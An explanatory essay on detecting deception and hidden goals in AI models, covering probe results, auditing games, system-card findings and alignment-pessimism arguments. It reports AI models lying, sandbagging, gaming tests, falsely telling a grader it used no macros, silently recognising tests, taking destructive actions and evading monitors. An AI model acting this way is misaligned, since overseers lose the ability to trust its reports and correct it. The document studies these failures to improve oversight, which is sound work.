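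A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that rare dangers require. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of AI agents that had falsified things. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Monitoring for a danger that occurs in 1 interaction in a million would require a false-alarm rate far below 1%.

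### When repeated chances help

A harmful plan may take many steps, each of which gives the monitor another chance to detect it. If the monitor has a 30% chance of detecting the plan at each of ten steps, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it at every step is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

But the 30% might instead mean that the monitor can detect 30% of the kinds of plan an AI could have and none of the rest. It would then either catch a plan at the first step or never catch it, so the chance of missing all ten steps would remain 70%. Even a fairly small blind spot can make a miss much more likely. Suppose the monitor can't detect 20% of plans and detects each step of the others 37.5% of the time. The average is still 30% per step, but the chance of missing all ten steps is about 21%.

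Google's plain linear probe had a blind spot of this kind. Suppose half of all attackers send ten short prompts each and the other half send ten very long ones. The probe would almost certainly catch anyone who used short prompts, but someone who used long ones would have about a 92% chance of getting all ten past it, so about 46% of all attackers would escape. The probe misses 56% of these prompts on average, and if the misses were independent, only 0.3% of attackers would escape. Developers therefore need to know how misses cluster as well as how often they happen.

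### Probes for deception

In misuse detection, the danger lies in what a user asks for, so an expert can usually label a request by reading it. Detecting a model's own deception is harder, because the same answer may be honest in one case and deceptive in another.

The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, cut off the end of each statement, and trained a linear probe on the activations for the last five remaining tokens. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's scores over the answer's tokens. They set the threshold so that about 1% of ordinary chat answers would exceed it, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. In one test,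 a model played a trading bot that could trade on an inside tip and then lie to its manager about it. They also found that linear probes outperformed probes built on sparse autoencoders, as Google's team did for harmful intent.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of the average score for each answer. With this corrected, the probe's hit rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

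Cooney and colleagues then tried several detectors on 31 open models told to lie, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. On these models, the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The Apollo-style probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold chosen on ordinary chat no longer separated them.

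Such failures may occur partly because models represent different types of deception differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results, although tests on synthetic data suggested that matching probes to types in advance often helps too.

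### The shortage of labelled deception

Developers can measure a probe's false-alarm rate by running it on ordinary traffic, since almost all of it is harmless. To measure its hit rate, they need examples of the danger itself. They need about 60 such examples, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the probe catches at least 95% of cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has such examples of strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

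An apparent example of deception can mislead in several ways. For instance, if developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may have learned a reflex without aiming to make Alice believe anything, just as a stick insect fools its predators without planning to.

A model that lies may also be playing a part. In one benchmark, a model guards secret documents under the White House and has to tell the President whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene as fiction, even describing its own rigid posture. When asked who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

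A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably come to believe this, in which case it was not lying when it said "I am Qwen".

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If a probe raises no alarm on the Alice model, the test records a miss, although there may have been no intent to deceive. An alarm at the White House scene counts as a hit, although the probe may only have detected fiction.

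Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider five workarounds for the problem and think each is useful but insufficient. Researchers could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but any deception it didn't write down would then be labelled honest. They could train a belief into a model, but would still have to check that the model held it. Studying agents doing realistic work looks more promising because an agent's actions may contradict what it says, although the reason may be unclear. A detector trained on simple cases might also work on serious ones, but a company is unlikely to delay a valuable product because of an alarm that nobody has shown to be reliable.

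### Testing on lies instead

The remaining suggestion is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, have taken this furthest. For *Telling FIBS*, they assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a statement. They usually label each transcript using the conversation itself. For example, a model gives a wrong answer on purpose and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

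The researchers then tested probes on agents with a hidden task that the user had not asked for. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". This turns a silent act of sabotage into a statement that is either true or false. On one set of tests, their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a strict threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a language-model monitor did. These agents were told to pursue the hidden task, so the tests don't show how well a probe would detect an agent that came up with the idea itself.

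Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied lies that nobody could detect from the text. Two models denied having the same secret goal, but only one had it. With their written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form. A probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. The probes also detected when models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions, with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

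These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, even though seven of the eight hidden-goal models came from their study. The extra training data and larger probes seem to have helped. But a simpler method did about as well on the hidden-goal models, with a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. It compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie when asked.

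The probe scored an AUROC of only 63% on a model trained to underperform in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that this model may not have believed it was underperforming, and the score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but the labelling problem remains, because researchers need some other way to find out which is wrong when a detector's output conflicts with a label.

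Another model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. Its probe caught 94% of false denials when the model was serving business customers and 2% when it was serving free users, at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal. Repeating the same question many times in the free-user setting would therefore help very little, which is one difficulty in searching a whole model for hidden goals.

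Testing on lies also leaves out deception that uses only true statements, such as reporting the tests that passed and omitting the rest. A follow-up question can expose some of these cases, but only if it is about the omitted information.

### Comparison with written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check it for signs of dangerous thoughts. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on models trained to hide something, this method had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above either probe. The comparison favoured this method because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes beat monitors that had no reasoning to read, so that result does not show that probes are better than monitors that do.

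Written reasoning is a good source of evidence today because models struggle to carry out complicated plans without it. But it does not always reflect what led to an answer, and models can do more and more without writing anything down.

A monitor that reads text can also fail in ways that a probe cannot. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model that FAR.AI trained to judge whether transcripts were safe. The model judged nearly all of them correctly, but approved its own transcripts when they contained help with biological weapons. Another model wrote a program that worked only for the one test it had seen, and its excuse persuaded a weaker monitor despite an explicit warning about this trick. A linear probe cannot be persuaded this way because it does not follow arguments. But it learns only from its training examples, while a language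 model can use its general knowledge to recognise unfamiliar kinds of trouble. It is a separate question whether a probe would still work after developers trained a model against it.

How much a probe adds to a text monitor depends on what it catches among the cases the text monitor misses:

P(both miss) = P(text monitor misses) × P(probe misses, given that the text monitor missed)

If a probe and a text monitor each miss 20% of cases, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same cases. In the latter situation, the probe adds only false alarms. A probe trained on labels from written reasoning is likely to share the text monitor's misses, because it may learn to recognise talk of deception instead of deception itself.

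The best evidence that a model's internals add information beyond its text comes from cases like the two identical denials, where a monitor can't tell the cases apart from the text alone. Even then, the probe may get some of its signal from words the model has written. In another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a hint led models to change answers they had believed. The probes worked with the written reasoning removed, but every score rose in the two model families where the researchers also tried leaving it in. Developers can measure how much a probe overlaps with a text monitor by collecting dangerous cases the monitor missed and counting how many the probe catches.

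## Auditing a model for goals the auditor has not been told about

An audit has to establish what a model would do in situations that have not come up yet, whereas a monitor can only catch a dangerous thought that occurs while the monitor is running. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger defines in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* as a model looking aligned during training because it is actively trying to, in order to achieve some other goal.

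In a passage that Segerie quotes in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Hubinger argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception during an inspection. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may not yet have a plan for seizing it. It may only have concluded that obeying an overseer is generally a good way to gain influence. In that case, an auditor who searched its activations for a plan to seize power would find nothing.

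The auditor can stage an opportunity for the model to act on a hidden goal, but this test works only if the model treats the opportunity as real. Otherwise, the auditor has to look for traces of the model's disposition to act on that goal while it processes ordinary inputs. As Hubinger argues, these traces need not include a detailed plan. The model might still represent its general strategy, or knowledge that it has no innocent reason to use, and experiments can test how often it does.

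### One audit, step by step

Researchers test auditing methods with blind auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and other teams try to find it. The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from that game and describe how it acquired its hidden goal.

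The experimenters trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score another model's answers during training. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The experimenters then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden goal was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. To win, an auditor had to find that goal, not just list the model's odd behaviors.

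An auditor might start by asking this model for an omelette recipe and get one with chocolate in it. Other prompts elicit requests for tips, as well as code that breaks conventions, so the auditor hypothesizes that these behaviors have a common cause.

The next step is to search the training data, if the developer provides it. A search for "reward model" finds the Oxford documents almost immediately, but the auditor has to think of searching for that term. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the job to AI agents, those with all the training data did worse than those with only the data from the first stage. The agents with all the data assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

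The auditor also prompts the model in ways that its training to hide its goal may not cover. One way is prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. Another is user persona sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and may reveal something it has learned to hide when speaking as the assistant.

The auditor then examines the model's internals while the model writes the recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Some descriptions identified the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

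The auditor can test whether such a representation affects behaviour by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers shifted its activations from "reward" towards "penalty", it gave odd numbers much more often. A random shift of the same kind had less effect. The auditor's final report should combine such evidence with the unusual behaviours it explains.

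Three of the four human teams found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Because no team had only one of the two, the game cannot show how much each contributed.

### What interpretability added to the data search

AI auditors can repeat the game many times without remembering the answer, so they allow finer comparisons. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%, about what four independent attempts would achieve if someone could recognise a correct answer among them (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). Both interpretability and data search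 were key to winning.

However, the interpretability tool may partly have been another way to search the data. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. In a real audit, the incriminating data might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular documents to find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their natural language autoencoder only on generic text and gave the agents no training data to search. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" In this model, at least, an auditor could read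 a trace of the hidden goal without staging an opportunity for harm.

The method still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and its results depended on which layer the researchers chose for the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model yielded descriptions of reward-model bias, but one trained two-thirds of the way through yielded descriptions of only particular habits. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the concept there. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no such findings to rely on and might have to train several autoencoders, which is expensive.

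### Hit rates on 56 models

Testing on a single implanted goal reveals little about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark with 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all.

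The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was correct. The table shows the agent's success rate with ordinary chat alone and with several additions. In the rows marked "assisted", a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Found the behaviour |
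|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods were behavioural. Internal tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On these models, five internal tools averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

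Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. By chatting alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. But it found the bias in 15 runs with assisted prefilling. No internal tool helped with the model that was positive only towards Anthropic researchers. With assisted user persona sampling, the agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

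Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. One audited model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Models much stronger than the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, now exist and might make better use of the same clue.

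The benchmark also doesn't show that behavioural methods are enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which auditors without access to model internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the results give hit rates but no false-alarm rate. The agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas a real developer would have to investigate all ten.

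### Whether the traces come from the implanting

Implanted behaviours may be easier to read than ones that arise in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They implanted the quirks using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

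How well four internal tools could recover a model's quirk varied greatly with the training method. Developers usually implant a quirk with a separate round of training at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues instead worked it into the model's original training data, it was often harder for the tools to detect. Detection was generally much harder still in another 96 models, which had learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones. But a goal that arose by accident would probably arise during ordinary training, which is closer to the conditions where the tools did worse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that measures of a test model's realism correlate with how well auditors do on it, though it does not establish that realism is the cause.

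In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the inputs had misled it. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

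The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They compared an agent that saw only the conversation with agents that could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped auditors find implanted behaviours.

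Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the cause stands out. An implanted quirk often shows up as a concept that nothing in the prompt accounts for, such as reward-model bias during a request for an omelette, while the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already. The tools' output mentioned both the cause and the mistake but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

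This result weakens the case for these tools, but it doesn't establish how well they would detect a hidden goal. The agents could only read activations, whereas a real auditor can also change them. A lasting goal might also resemble an implanted quirk more than a misread function, since the current prompt wouldn't explain either the goal or the quirk. But if the goal becomes active only in rare circumstances, an auditor reading ordinary conversations might have nothing unusual to find.

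### What audits found before release

Developers also use these methods on models they intend to sell, and describe the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder indicated that the model had inferred from little evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

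Nobody had planted this fault, and the interpretation led the researchers to a cause they could check. It is less clear that they needed to look inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues examined this case and three others from the same research, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An auditor would still have to choose between the guesses, so the tool may have saved effort even if the causes could have been found without it.

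A model may recognise a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated such recognition in 16% of transcripts, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens produced a description that suggested recognition, so the percentages are not the model's own estimates of the chance that it is being tested. But the measure moved in the expected direction when they made the prompts more realistic, and when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested.

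Claude Mythos Preview provided a more troubling example during training. The model was instructed not to write any macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it wrote one and added a line to its code saying it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model meant this line to mislead whatever graded its work, though it never stated that motive in writing.

The system card for that model, published in April 2026, also describes experiments in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested. This made the model behave more deceptively, and the increase was larger than in recent earlier models. Good behaviour in a staged scenario may therefore depend partly on recognising that it is staged, which weakens the evidence from every test the model passes. An auditor who could only observe the model's answers could not directly compare its behaviour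 with and without this inhibition.

The later system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic says its analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model knows these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic also reports that the model recognizes tests and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and that it does not always put this into words.

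Anthropic does not treat such readings as proof. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes include false details about the text, and they could contain similar errors about the model's reasoning, where there is nothing to check them against. The researchers therefore give more weight to recurring themes than to single claims. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

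### How often an audit would miss

Anthropic tested its own audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who normally works on such audits had two hours to judge the results.

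The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated report alone exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements of intent, but the software left it out when summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

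Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging but doesn't establish a high hit rate, since a method that caught only 37% of such models would catch all three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide or to behave well during tests. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose subtle errors looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

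People who run these games can reasonably reply that they have to implant goals because nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models to test on. They can make the games harder, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. In their results, the average success rate across tools was 51% on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest. Nobody knows what the rate would be for a goal that arose by accident, and it could fall outside that range.

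The auditors' expectations also differ. A team that knows a model has a hidden goal will keep looking after its first ten ideas fail, while a team auditing a product has to decide when to stop. Treutlein and colleagues partly corrected for this by including harmless models, so the auditor could not assume that every model was harmful. But the auditor still knew to look for sabotage. A real audit has to cover goals that nobody has thought of, and Anthropic acknowledges that showing an audit has caught everything is difficult.

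### What an auditor can certify

The public also has to decide how far to trust the auditor's access and independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits by outside organisations. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

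The levels differ partly in whether the auditor has access to the model's internals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that outside auditors can generally only send inputs to an unreleased model and read its outputs. Auditors with only this access could not repeat the experiment that suppressed Mythos Preview's representations of being tested, and would have to rely on the company's account of the result.

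Only level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but the model could still be deceptive. A company could give auditors all its documents, weights and training data and still have a model with a goal that neither the company nor the auditors could find. The levels measure how much an outsider can trust the audit's account of the evidence, but the methods described above limit what that evidence can establish.

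An auditor today could defend a statement such as "we examined this version of the model for two weeks, with this access, and found no sign of a hidden goal". The statement would be more useful if it included how often the same procedure finds implanted goals and how those goals were implanted in the test models. These experiments do not support the claim "this model has no hidden goals". Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change, because a conclusion can become misleading within days if the developer alters the model or the software around it.

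## Which of the three failures alignment pessimism depends on

An audit that finds no hidden goal will reassure some people but leave others almost as worried. Some of those still worried may distrust the audit, while others have reasons for pessimism that no audit could remove. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask whether the argument for pessimism depends on people being unable to prove that an AI is harmless, to list what it represents, or to notice that it means harm.

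The best-known version of the argument is *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as general as the human mind, will kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, publishes it.

### What Yudkowsky claims about opacity

Five of the claims matter most here, and readers often run them together.

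| Number | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nobody knows what goes on inside the model, including whether it is planning to kill us | Detection |
| 26 | Knowing that a model is planning this would not let us build a stronger one that isn't | Repair |
| 27 | Training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly hides them | Keeping a detector reliable |
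| 31 | An AI that thinks strategically can choose its behaviour to deceive us | Testing by behaviour |
| 33 | The AI's concepts may be too alien to translate into human terms | Detection and enumeration |

The opacity premise is that people don't understand the model's internals and that its behaviour can mislead them. If the behaviour were trustworthy, people could manage without understanding the numbers behind it, as passengers do with jet engines. Alien concepts would be a reason to expect this ignorance to persist despite research. The claims about repair and about training against a detector concern what people could do once they can read some of the model's thoughts.

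One can therefore accept some of these claims and reject others. In 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their views on each argument separately in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

The claim of total ignorance is no longer literally true, because auditors have since read traces of an implanted goal from a model's activations. But nobody can yet reliably answer Yudkowsky's question, "So was it planning how to kill us or not?", for a capable model that is trying to hide its plans.

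Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could do something big enough to stop others from building a dangerous one, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for certainty or "provable" alignment. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that reducing it from there to under 5% would probably take only slightly more effort.

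Other pessimists want more. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) lists things that nobody knows how to check in an AI that designs nanotechnology, such as whether it is thinking only about a particular room, whether it is directing its efforts at the intended goal, and whether it is unable to think about humans. Showing that an AI is unable to think about humans would require a proof or a complete list of what it can represent. A detector could at best show that no such thoughts had been detected.

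### Trying each failure in the argument

In short, the argument for alignment pessimism is that a powerful AI will probably have goals that conflict with human survival, and that people will run it because they cannot tell that it means them harm, and it will kill them. "Cannot tell" could refer to any of the three failures, and the argument is stronger with some than with others.

Suppose that only verification fails. Nobody can prove anything about the AI, but auditors have a detector that catches 99% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of aligned ones. Someone who thought a model had a 30% chance of being misaligned would lower that to about 0.4% after a clean result, far below the risk that Yudkowsky would accept. People can judge whether a model is aligned well enough to act, so the argument fails at its second step.

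A pessimist could reply that small risks add up. If developers released 200 such models, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be about 55%. If a single misaligned model could kill everyone, this is a good reason to want something close to proof. But Yudkowsky has a different worry, that developers are not on course to make even one powerful AI reasonably safe.

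Suppose instead that only enumeration fails. The list of features stays incomplete, perhaps because many of the AI's concepts are alien, but the detector works. The argument for pessimism fails in this case too. The bank's monitor for French invoices caught every harmful payment without a list of the network's features, and an auditor could recognise a plan to disable human oversight without understanding how the same AI thinks about topology. If the alien concepts make the plan itself unrecognisable, detection has failed too.

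An incomplete list would be more serious for Bensinger, because a developer could not confirm that an AI was unable to think about certain topics. That would rule out one way of building a safe AI, but it would not stop people from noticing that an AI was unsafe.

Suppose detection fails, so the detector flags aligned models as often as misaligned ones. A clean result is then no evidence either way, so someone who began at 30% stays at 30%. If behaviour is misleading too, people get no warning before they run the AI, and the argument for pessimism holds. A complete list of features would not help if nobody could tell from it which models were dangerous, as with the reviewer who found nothing wrong in the bank's list.

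Pessimists also need verification to fail, since a proof that an AI would never attempt serious harm would make a detector unnecessary. They hardly have to argue that it does, because nobody has produced a useful safety proof for even a small language model. The opacity premise therefore in practice depends on detection failing.

The failure of detection justifies pessimism only if misalignment already seemed likely, because the failure does not itself make the AI dangerous. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of misalignment would still think so after learning that the detector was useless.

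### How much a clean audit should change someone's mind

Real detectors fall between perfect and useless. For example, an audit might have a 60% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The hit rate is close to that of the best method on AuditBench's implanted behaviours, but the false-alarm rate is an assumption.

A misaligned model passes this audit 40% of the time and an aligned one 95% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. If the estimated probability of misalignment was 30% before the audit, a pass lowers the odds from 3 to 7 to about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of 15%. A fail multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

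| Estimate before the audit | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 39% |
| 30% | 15% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 98% | 99.9% |

Two people can therefore agree on how good the audit is and still disagree about whether to release the model. A clean result halves the estimated risk for the person who began at 30% but barely changes it for the person who began at 99%.

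An audit would have to be much better to reassure both. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. Its last column shows how many misaligned test models an audit would have to catch without a miss to demonstrate the required hit rate with 95% confidence.

| Change in estimate after a clean result | Hit rate needed | Test models caught without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 1% | 98% | about 130 |
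| From 99% to 50% | 99% | about 310 |
| From 99% to 1% | 99.99% | about 31,000 |

Anthropic's test of its own audit had three saboteurs. The value of a clean result depends mostly on how often the audit misses a problem, so reducing false alarms would hardly help. Even with no false alarms, the audit would have to catch about 98% of problems for a clean result to lower the probability of one from 30% to 1%. The false alarm rate matters a great deal when interpreting an alarm.

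Someone whose starting estimate is 99% asks for something close to verification, even if they don't ask for a proof. This is consistent, but the demand comes from the starting estimate rather than from any special weakness in interpretability, so the disagreement is about whether 99% is reasonable.

MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Some pessimists start from odds like these, though the figure is not an estimate that any particular model is misaligned. Bensinger argues that complex safety-critical software usually goes wrong in ways nobody expected, especially when it is new, poorly understood and built in a race. Against the view that uncertainty should make people hopeful, he quotes Yudkowsky's point that not knowing whether you will win the lottery does not make your chances 50-50. Even so, Bensinger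 describes the situation as extremely dire rather than hopeless.

The lottery comparison shows that uncertainty alone does not justify an estimate of 50%, but the comparison doesn't justify 99% either. An estimate that high requires evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Evidence about training could bring the two sides closer, which a moderately good audit cannot do.

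The two sides may also disagree about the hit rate. Auditors measure it on goals that researchers implanted, and a pessimist may expect a clever deceiver to be much harder to catch. Suppose someone thinks the hit rate for a real deceiver is equally likely to be 60%, as measured, or 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. A clean result then lowers their estimate of the probability of deception from 30% to only about 23%.

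### A better scan or more layers

One response is to improve the detector until it can be used to answer Yudkowsky's question. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of the opacity premise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He also thinks the failure to catch models "red-handed" in deceitful thoughts helps explain why some people find the arguments for danger compelling and others find them laughable.

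Amodei regards opacity as a problem that research can solve. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of fault, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI to follow a disease. Such a scan is a form of detection, because it offers a high probability of finding faults rather than proof that there are none. He also hopes to block every jailbreak systematically, which would require something like verification.

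In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on such a scan within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore proposed that democracies use export controls on chips to build a lead of a year or two, and spend part of that time on interpretability before going further.

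The scan is still far from reliable, with 2027 only weeks away. Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text has helped find real faults before release, but auditing agents that used it failed to find an implanted goal at least 85% of the time. Every improvement helps, as Amodei said in 2025, but the results so far would not lower a 30% estimate to anywhere near 1%.

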